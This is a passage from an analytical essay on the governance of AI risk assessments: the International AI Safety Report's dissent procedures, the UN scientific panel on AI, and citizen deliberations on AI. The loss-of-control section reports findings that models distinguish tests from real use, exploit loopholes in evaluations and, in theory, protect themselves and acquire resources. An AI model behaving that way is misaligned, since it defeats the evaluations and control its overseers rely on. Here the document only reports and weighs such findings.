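Under the rules, the chair and the secretariat are to seek consensus within the advisory panel. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a nearly final version of the report, and anyone who still disagrees can have their disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

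This arrangement gives a minority no veto, unlike the 90 per cent rule at Asilomar in 2017 and the consensus rule in the European Commission's expert group. A panel member cannot remove a statement, but can explain their objections to readers without resigning or refusing to sign.

However, this right belongs only to the panel, and not to the writers, senior advisers or outside reviewers, many of whom are better placed than a government official to find a technical error. Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of AI, was a senior adviser to both the interim report and the 2026 edition. So was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings. They can hardly both have agreed with every paragraph. The report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, but it does not show where either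 man disagreed.

In 2024, one of the 32 panel members used the right to record a dissenting view. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, thought the interim report's tone "excessively negative". He worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that the report would lose influence as a result. In a second note, he asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information, and regulations that might help. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

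The interim report meets half of the test proposed earlier for how a panel should treat its critics. It includes Seoighe's objections but doesn't reply to them directly. To judge whether the tone really was too negative, a reader has to compare his note with the text.

Contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The quoted sentence doesn't identify the questions or the people who disagree. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no section for differing views, though the rules also allow them to appear as footnotes.

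It is uncertain whether the rule still applies. The procedures covered only the two versions of the first report and were due to be reviewed before any later report. In July 2025, the UK government web page that hosts them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still included a statement that panel members could have dissenting views noted. The page's change log records a new list of members but no new rules.

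A lack of recorded dissent could mean that the panel was satisfied, that the writers had already dealt with its objections, or that nominees saw little point in adding a footnote. The chair could help readers tell these apart by stating how often he overruled the panel and on which subjects, but the rules do not require this.

### Loss of control in three editions

Loss of control is a good test of these procedures because the contributors' views on it differ so much. The interim report traced the concern to the AI pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind. They disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

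The International AI Safety Report also explained why the dispute was hard to settle. Mathematical models suggest that many goal-directed AI agents would protect themselves and acquire resources, as Omohundro had warned. But most of these models assume that an agent's goal is chosen at random, and developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems. The observations were also mixed. More capable systems find more ways to follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose, yet some newer models had been easier to control because developers had better tools for training them. There was no agreed method for turning this evidence into a probability.

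The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept the interim report's three groups of experts, but described the third group as seeing a risk of "modest" rather than low likelihood. It still reported agreement about existing systems, while noting that AI systems had made modest advances since May 2024 towards the abilities they would need to undermine human control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda published a few months later, relies on the report for both that agreement and the lack of consensus about likelihood.

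As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, and considered the likelihood of a future one disputed. But they reported that models had become better at working autonomously, and that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model's release.

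This finding weakens the part of the assessment that experts agree on. They base their belief that current models cannot escape control largely on test results. If some models behave differently when they recognise a test, good results are less reassuring than they were in 2024. The judgement may still be correct, since a model that performs badly at long tasks in ordinary use is probably not hiding great skill. But it needs more evidence from outside tests.

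Of the named dissents in the interim report, Seoighe's complaint about tone comes closest to this subject. The report refers to the experts who consider loss of control implausible only as "some experts", without giving a number. But the writers cite published work on both sides, so a reader can look up the arguments.

In Andy Stirling's terms, this treatment opens the question up instead of closing it down. But a minister who reads that experts' opinions range from "implausible" to "likely" learns little about which to believe. Bengio seems to have recognised this problem, because in 2024 he promised that later editions would sometimes be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were. For the 2026 edition, his team also used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the Forecasting Research Institute.

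### Governments that join and leave

The interim report had nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and the OECD joined later. The United States took part at first, with Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce as its nominee in 2024. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, names Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department.

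The United States declined to support the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries (still including China) and three international organisations each nominated a panel member. The edition repeatedly uses the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate only if the two are counted together.

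A country that nominates an expert to the report's panel has agreed to read the draft and comment on it, which is much less than approving the text. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the report as "backed by" the panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

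For the same reason, the American withdrawal hardly damaged the report's credibility. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 edition, and the main American developers reviewed it. The evidence does not depend on who nominated the experts. If governments had to approve every line, as they do for the summaries of climate reports, an unwilling United States could have stayed in and weakened the text.

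The loss is mostly political. The report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, but the United States, which has the most power over the leading AI companies, no longer supports it. American officials will find it easier to dismiss a report that their own government had no part in.

### Scope, balance and a single chair

Pouget and colleagues thought the report had accomplished a great deal in a short time, but they objected that it covered only general-purpose AI. The interim report attributed this limit to a lack of time and to the belief that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest while its risks were the least understood. It acknowledged that specialised systems could also cause serious harm, such as biased hiring decisions and car crashes.

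Bengio and his colleagues had more time to prepare the 2026 edition, but they narrowed its scope. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced capabilities. Bengio explained that they had consulted extensively and that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it moved the report further from what Seoighe and the signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for. The 2026 edition still covers some social questions, in chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

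The report's regional balance depends on which group one counts. The interim report noted that the nominating countries came from all of the United Nations' regional groups, but most of the people they nominated could only comment. Of the organisations that employed the 2026 edition's 33 writers, only Concordia AI in Beijing seems to be based outside Europe and North America. The senior advisers are more varied. They include researchers in Brazil, Chile and China, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, while most of the writers specialise in computer science or AI policy. Recruiting a wider range of writers would improve the balance more than adding another nominee, because writers decide which studies a chapter discusses.

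Bengio's own position raises the most difficult question, because he has warned about loss of control for years and directs research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. As chair, he also chooses the report's writers, and his own institute supplies part of the secretariat. He tries to keep his roles apart. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued for an international agreement on AI as a researcher and not as chair, since the report makes no policy recommendations. But he also said about the report's findings that "we can't be in total denial about those risks", and few readers will keep track of which role he is speaking in.

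The text gives some reason to trust the chair. The interim report called the risk of losing control over existing systems negligible and the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious". If he had wanted to alarm people, he could have chosen stronger words, and nobody could have overruled him. His influence on scope is harder to judge, because narrowing the report to emerging risks gave more prominence to the dangers that concern him most.

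A single editor has practical advantages. Bengio's team finished the interim report about six months after the summit, and no government or company could delay it by withholding consent. The writers still found annual publication too slow and issued an interim update in October 2025. A committee of chairs with different views might have taken longer, but two co-chairs who disagreed about loss of control could probably have kept to the schedule and made the report more convincing to sceptics.

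The 2026 edition refers readers to other assessments for human rights, fairness and privacy, such as the one by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

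## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations filled its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a worldwide open call, and the panel's 40 members write the text themselves. By contrast, thirty countries have had a place on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, mostly because Britain invited them to a summit. The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, researchers in Sweden objected that readers could not tell how the members had reached agreement or which of them had interests at stake.

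### Forty names from 2,600 applications

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by a resolution that no country opposed. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for members, who serve in a personal capacity. Once a year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. They present it to governments at a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

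The resolution required the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to recommend people with outstanding expertise and an interdisciplinary perspective, and to balance the list by geography and gender. At most two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes an earlier draft, in which a committee of twenty would have chosen the members. Governments would have nominated and elected half the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. In the final version, Guterres drew up the list and the Assembly only had to approve it.

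The call was open for five weeks in the autumn of 2025. The panel's FAQ reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. With so many applicants, Guterres could probably have chosen many expert and balanced groups that met the published criteria, some much more worried about AI than others. The FAQ lists the criteria but doesn't explain how they were weighed.

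In February 2026, the United States asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" important technologies. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States also called the selection "nontransparent" and objected that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies of this kind.

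The panel has no power to regulate, and the United States could have forced a vote on the resolution six months earlier but let it pass. At the same meeting, it did force a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes. The complaint about selection is stronger, since the resolution did not require Guterres to explain why he chose one qualified applicant over another.

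Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over his links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so a country with doubts about one person could only abstain or vote against the whole list.

Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The *International AI Safety Report* has had published procedures since 2024.

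### Passports, disciplines and employers

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. By the UN's regional groups, 15 members come from Western Europe and the countries grouped with it, such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Ten come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

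The panel is less geographically dispersed by workplace than by nationality. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that eight members hold posts at universities in the United States. Of the eight Africans, four are professors in North America or Europe, at Princeton, Dalhousie, Luxembourg and ETH Zürich. They may still know their home countries well, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But a rule based on workplace instead of nationality would have produced a different panel.

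The members' disciplines are less varied than their nationalities. About thirty of the forty are computer scientists or AI engineers. The others include two physicists, a physician, a philosopher, the economist Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a specialist in children's rights online, and Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. As the only economist, Teo had to help colleagues from other fields judge how AI will affect jobs and growth. None of the biographies describes a lawyer or a trade unionist.

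Seven members work for companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, but none works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Employees of the leading developers could review drafts of Bengio's other report but did not write them, whereas Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Maximilian Nickel of Meta are full authors on the UN panel. They know things about large models that few professors do, but their employers have a direct interest in what the panel tells governments.

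The panel has forty seats for 193 countries, so most countries could not have a member, and no member comes from Central Asia or a Pacific island state. The panel could more easily have included people known for opposing views on loss of control over AI. Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree on that issue and both advised the International AI Safety Report, are not members.

The resolution also excludes military AI, so the panel's members leave out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. Like the organisers at Asilomar in 1975, the governments that wrote this mandate excluded a subject that many people consider among the most dangerous. Military AI is also hard to exclude completely. The panel devotes two pages to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for decades, an ability that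 an army could use as readily as a criminal.

### What "broad consensus" means

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March. By the end of June its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. At the report's launch, Ressa said they had written it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

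The disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It then claims "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Ressa described the agreement differently to reporters, calling the text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on".

These two accounts conflict. If all forty members had agreed on every statement, they would not have needed the disclaimer. The disclaimer means that members may disagree with any sentence, and readers cannot tell which sentences are disputed or by how many members. Ressa also assumes that negotiation removes only the most alarming claims, but a member who considered loss of control implausible would have had just as much trouble getting that view into the text.

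The panel's members describe their mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus. They do this fairly well in economics. They cite both a study that found a 15 per cent relative fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect. They also report that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of ten or more, and explain which assumptions cause the difference.

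The UN panel is much less open about disagreement over loss of control. Five months earlier, Bengio and his colleagues had described the likelihood of a future loss of control as disputed. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and does not mention experts who doubt it. It predicts "self-organizing and self-improving agents" as a possible long-term trajectory, but gives no date or probability. At the launch, Bengio was more careful and made two points that would have been worth including in the report. He said that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for this, and that he was agnostic about how soon AI might design its own successors.

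The members give seven examples of areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include AI's effects on jobs, productivity and the environment, its supply chain, its influence on culture and human autonomy, whether governance measures work, and how much AI helps people outside governments develop biological weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples, although researchers disagree about it at least as much as about productivity.

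A short deadline explains some of this. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel's first comprehensive report would come out in 2027, and the panel plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment before then. It also promises to consult outside experts more widely.

### The argument over independence

The Swedish criticism came from five researchers at Umeå University in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the panel had played down its disagreements, had not published its members' interests or explained its priorities, and had relied on evidence from the companies it was meant to assess. They stressed that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the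 panel, and reportedly threatened to leave the European Commission's expert group over its passage on long-term risks.

They misquoted the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members object to something. The actual wording allows for 39 of them endorsing everything. Their main complaint still holds, because readers don't know which case is closer to the truth.

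The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so. The negotiations strengthened this rule, since a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure. The complaint about interests is that the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations. The preliminary report contains none.

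Other international bodies handle experts' declarations of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a standing committee reviews the declarations confidentially. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from work in which they have a stake. The committee is probably more important, because publishing members' employers does not stop members from drafting passages about those employers.

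The panel's page on open-source AI, for example, describes Meta's Llama models as "powerful", mentions Google's Gemma series, and names Sberbank's GigaChat, citing a post on the bank's corporate blog. Three panel members, Nickel, Barral and Neznamov, work for these companies. A survey of open models could hardly leave out Llama, and nothing suggests that the three wrote the passage about their employers' products, but readers have no way to find out whether they did.

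The resolution also calls for voluntary contributions to be made public. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder with roots in the technology industry. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The amounts matter because, according to the secretariat, the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

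Tucker and colleagues are only partly right about developers' evidence. They cite the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling, and treat it as coming from developers or organisations close to them. But METR, the main source of such estimates, accepts no payment from companies for its evaluations. The pages on Mythos are a better example of reliance on developers' evidence, because they describe the model's discoveries largely from Anthropic's announcements. Some of their figures, however, come from Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

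The panel also cites its own members' work. Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote the article it cites to explain why language models produce fluent falsehoods. Anna Korhonen co-wrote the study it cites for its estimate that more than a thousand neglected languages have the foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems. The panel supports its warning that safety largely depends on "developer goodwill" by citing the report that Bengio chairs. Such citations are hard to avoid because experts are chosen for having done relevant research, but they give outside reviewers something specific to check.

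Six of the panel's eight main findings concern matters such as the concentration of computing power, neglected languages, disinformation and human rights. Of the other two, one deals with autonomous AI agents and one with the difficulty of measuring AI's capabilities. These findings do not support Tucker and colleagues' claim that the panel foregrounds catastrophic risk while giving "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. Their impression may come from the launch, where Bengio spoke of "catastrophic outcomes". But the critics are right that the members do not explain how they chose or ranked their topics.

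The panel's wider membership may well have affected which harms it noticed. It reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also discusses medical AI in Rwanda and Kenya and the needs of small farmers. The mandate to cover benefits as well as risks encouraged this breadth too, so membership doesn't fully explain it. The resolution restricts members to existing research, which they admit comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. A computer scientist from Kampala can point out that nobody has studied informal workers in Uganda, but the panel can't commission a study.

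### What the climate panel does differently

Tucker and colleagues compare the UN panel with the IPCC, and a reporter at the launch did the same. Both bodies summarise existing research, but the IPCC's procedure is in most respects slower and more formal.

Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) need a nomination from a government or an observer organisation, and a bureau elected by governments chooses among the nominees. The UN's open call was fairer to scientists whose governments dislike them. But the IPCC has far more people to do the work. Its 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors, so several specialists could check most chapters.

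The UN panel has most to learn about review. The IPCC sends its drafts to governments and to any expert who registers, and later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The 2021 volume received more than 78,000 comments. This process comes close to meeting Longino's condition that a community must visibly take up criticism. Errors still get through, as in 2007, when the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although reviewers had questioned the claim. Because the comments and replies were on record, a 2010 inquiry could establish that the authors had not responded properly. The material the UN panel published in July would not be enough for a similar inquiry into a disputed sentence in its report.

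The IPCC also defines its probability terms numerically, so that "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in 2009 that ordinary readers took such phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent, even with the definitions available, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped readers interpret them. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members could accept that sentence whether they think the probability is 1 per cent or 40 per cent. Asking each member for a number would show whether they agree about the size of the risk as well as the wording.

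Government approval of the text is the one IPCC practice the UN panel has good reason to avoid. In 2014 governments removed figures comparing emissions by countries' income from an IPCC summary, though the material stayed in the full report. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the AI panel's findings in the same way. According to the FAQ, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the members write that they had full discretion over the content.

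Governments have given the panel little structure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have an assembly of member states that sets rules for conflicts of interest and report preparation. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution instead. They also did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the panel's secretariat, but that office now coordinates the panel and raises its money. Three editors from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on content.

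At the launch, reporters mostly wanted the panel to go further. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. An AFP reporter argued that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as had happened to some extent with the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen this happen had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate.

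The panel does not entirely follow that advice. Its members write that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. They also describe a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Both ideas may be sensible, but they are recommendations, and the second would give more work to the United Nations, which hosts the panel.

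In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise between independence and government approval. It wanted the panel to publish notes of dissenting opinions. To win political support, it also proposed that a separate advisory council approve each report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Amendments would need the same majority. The council could still weaken a report, but no single member could block it.

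## Citizens deliberating on AI risk

Specialists make up the United Nations panel and write the International AI Safety Report, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept. Organisers of mini-publics put such questions to ordinary people, who get time, information and a chance to question experts. Since 2023, governments, universities, campaigners and AI companies have held mini-publics or similar exercises on AI.

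### Three methods, step by step

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987. It borrowed the idea from American medicine, where panels of doctors agreed on treatments, and replaced the doctors with lay people. The organisers choose a subject, and an advisory committee approves a briefing paper. The organisers then invite applications, originally through newspaper advertisements and later through letters to a random sample. They pick about fifteen applicants of different ages, occupations and regions who have no special knowledge of the subject.

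Over two preparatory weekends, the citizens read the briefing paper, write the questions they want answered and help to choose the experts. The conference lasts three or four days and is open to the public. After the experts answer the questions, the citizens cross-examine them and then withdraw to write their conclusions with a facilitator's help. They normally look for wording everyone accepts instead of voting, though they can record a minority view. On the last day, the experts may correct only factual errors, and the citizens present their text to politicians and the press.

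A Danish panel writes both its questions and its answers, so its organisers have less control than most organisers do. They can still steer the panel by choosing the subject, the briefing paper and the list of available experts. The panel also tends to use cautious wording because it seeks consensus, and one stubborn member can block a sentence, as industry members did in the European Commission's expert group.

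The American political scientist Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s. In a jury, 12 to 24 people spend several days considering one question, called the charge. A citizens' assembly is a larger version, which *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes as taking about 100 people and 20 days. Organisers usually recruit by a two-stage lottery. They send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, then draw members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and similar characteristics.

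The organisers also choose the witnesses and write the briefing material, often overseen by a group whose members disagree about the subject. Facilitators run discussions at small tables and try to stop confident speakers from dominating. The citizens then draft recommendations and vote on them, often by secret ballot. The vote counts let readers see how large the minority was.

The draw corrects for age and sex but not automatically for opinion, and people who give up several weekends to discuss AI may care about it more than most people do. Climate Assembly UK addressed a similar problem in 2020 by also matching its members to the population by how worried they were about climate change. Bias in the question members are given is harder to correct. In DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for organisers, the issue is defined before the assembly meets. A jury asked how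 a hospital should use AI may therefore never discuss whether the hospital should use it at all.

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider an issue. Pollsters survey a random sample and invite respondents to deliberate. The briefing material gives arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory group checks it for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of about ten, with a human moderator or, online, software that manages speaking turns. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. Afterwards, everyone privately answers the original questionnaire again.

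A control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating. If support for a proposal rises by 12 percentage points among participants and by 4 in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 8 points. The private questionnaire also removes the pressure to agree in front of others. But the organisers write the options, and a participant who dislikes all of them can't add one, whereas a member of a Danish panel could.

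### Eleven people at the Bletchley summit

Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter about the Bletchley summit's guest list, also ran a People's Panel on AI during the week of the summit. The panel's eleven members spent four days following the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit, and discussing what they heard with professional facilitators. Much of their evidence therefore came from talks that others had arranged for different audiences.

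According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), the panel's members were glad to hear about the creative industries, education, jobs and elections. They also welcomed that the governments had acknowledged that AI safety matters. They recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI, training for people whose work would change, and a continuing role for citizens in governing AI.

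Connected by Data, which organised the panel, also campaigns for the last of these. The members may well have reached that conclusion on their own, since people who have just spent four days being consulted have reason to value consultation, but the result would have been more convincing if the organiser had no position on it. The British government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to it.

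### What 1,000 Americans wanted from OpenAI

*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), is the most detailed account of a public exercise on AI risk. CIP, a nonprofit that seeks to give the public more influence over technology, ran the exercise with OpenAI as a "committed audience", meaning that OpenAI promised to attend a discussion with participants and to consider and respond to the findings. OpenAI did not promise to adopt any of them.

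A thousand Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, used a website over two weeks in June 2023 to compare statements about what a person might want guaranteed before regarding AI as safe. They saw two statements at a time, picked the one that mattered more to them, and could add their own. The software ranked all the statements by how often they won. This was closer to an interactive survey than to a jury, because participants did not read balanced briefings, question experts or discuss the choices with one another.

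CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44. The five most popular all came from participants. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about 0.3 per cent. Writing most of the statements therefore did not put CIP's own wording at the top, though participants may simply have written broader statements, which are easier to agree with. The fourth most popular, for example, was about making sure that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people", which hardly anyone objects to.

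The most popular statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The second most popular was that AI should be sufficiently regulated, and the least popular was that regulations should be removed and AI left to "run wild". When CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific danger, the highest of which was misuse.

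The exact ranks mean less than these broad results. A statement about AI spreading misinformation came eighth, and one about its use for disinformation came thirty-fifth. Specialists distinguish the two by whether the falsehood is deliberate, but the participants probably didn't care so much more about one than the other.

CIP's moderation rules shaped the result more than its own statements did. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, as any organiser would, but also anything it "could not action on". It gave the example of a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. People can reasonably hold that view, and several thousand researchers and public figures have since signed statements against building superintelligence. Removing such statements meant that the results could show whether Americans wanted AI regulated, but not whether they wanted less of it built.

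CIP deserves credit for publishing the rule and the example. It set out to learn which risks developers should test their models for, and it reported that people's main concerns went beyond testing.

Six participants later spoke with OpenAI. CIP had chosen them from the first few people who expressed interest, after short calls to check that they were serious, so they were not a representative sample, but they explained what the rankings meant. One said that satellite navigation had stopped her memorising routes. She feared that ChatGPT would make people lose the ability to think critically in the same way, and could see herself "falling into that same trap".

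The six recommendations are CIP's own interpretation, whereas a Danish panel would have written the recommendations itself. CIP's include testing for overreliance, monitoring harms after a model's release and sharing data on how people really use it.

### Panels in Belgium and Switzerland

Belgium organised a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and drew 60 of the people invited at random. The panel met over three weekends, starting in February. The process was bilingual and had an oversight committee.

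Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by one of the organisers, says that the members wrote a vision of what is and isn't desirable instead of a list of recommendations. The vision has nine key messages. The first, as reproduced in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), is that AI should assist people at work without replacing them, and that workers, companies and unions will all have to adapt. A vision leaves politicians free to decide how to act on it, but it also makes it hard to tell later whether they ignored it.

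Press Club Brussels pointed to a gap between the citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act, particularly on AI's environmental effects and on deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). The gap on deepfakes is smaller than this suggests, because the Act requires people who publish them to disclose that they are artificial. The citizens could not have closed the gap, because they presented their messages on 25 May 2024, four days after the Council gave the Act its final approval.

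In 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The centre reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses and that 40 citizens deliberated for four full days. They made 20 proposals, which the centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* summarises under privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The centre presents itself as a source of independent knowledge, and it doesn't sell chatbots. But EPFL trains AI researchers, so it is unlikely to ask citizens whether it should train fewer.

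The European Commission has since used a larger panel, of about 150 citizens from all 27 member states, on the broader subject of strengthening democracy, with AI as one topic among several. The panel held three sessions over three months and made 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work, but almost any later policy would be consistent with that promise.

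### When AI companies ask the questions

Meta has paid for some of the largest deliberations on AI. In 2023 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum about generative AI, which produces text and images. The forum had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Tech Policy Press discusses two forums on chatbots and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and reports that participants in both were open to many uses as long as companies kept them properly informed.

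In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on AI agents, with 503 people in India and the United States. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised that the findings would be public and named CIP as an adviser. Stanford's involvement and the public findings protect the forum against crude manipulation, but the guiding questions still steer the discussion. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. They are sensible questions for a company designing a product, but they assume that the product will exist. On Stanford FSI's page about the forum, a Meta vice-president says that the forum helps companies develop products "responsive to public opinion".

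In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider proposals from Colorado's AI act. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers, not generative AI. The lab compared participants' answers with those of control groups. An exercise like this is more useful to legislators than a vision, because participants judge specific rules that a state can keep, change or drop.

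Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed the rules for their models in response to public input. Anthropic and CIP asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on the resulting principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed tasks equally well. This was a research model, but Anthropic later said it had added a principle about disability rights from the project to the rules for Claude 3. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules, and the company adopted some changes where they disagreed.

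Neither exercise was a mini-public in the strict sense, because participants did not study the subject together. Both show that companies sometimes act on public input, contrary to the complaint that they never do. But each company asked how its models should behave and decided for itself which answers to use. Neither asked whether to train a more powerful model, or how fast.

There is less evidence that sponsors influence the answers once they have set the question. Participants in the exercise for OpenAI strongly demanded regulation, which an AI company would have little reason to encourage. The Belgian government and the Swiss university, neither of which sells AI, heard similar wishes for human control and oversight. Similar answers to such general questions are weak evidence on their own, but they suggest that critics of sponsorship should first examine how sponsors choose the questions.

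### New risks, different rankings or questions of value?

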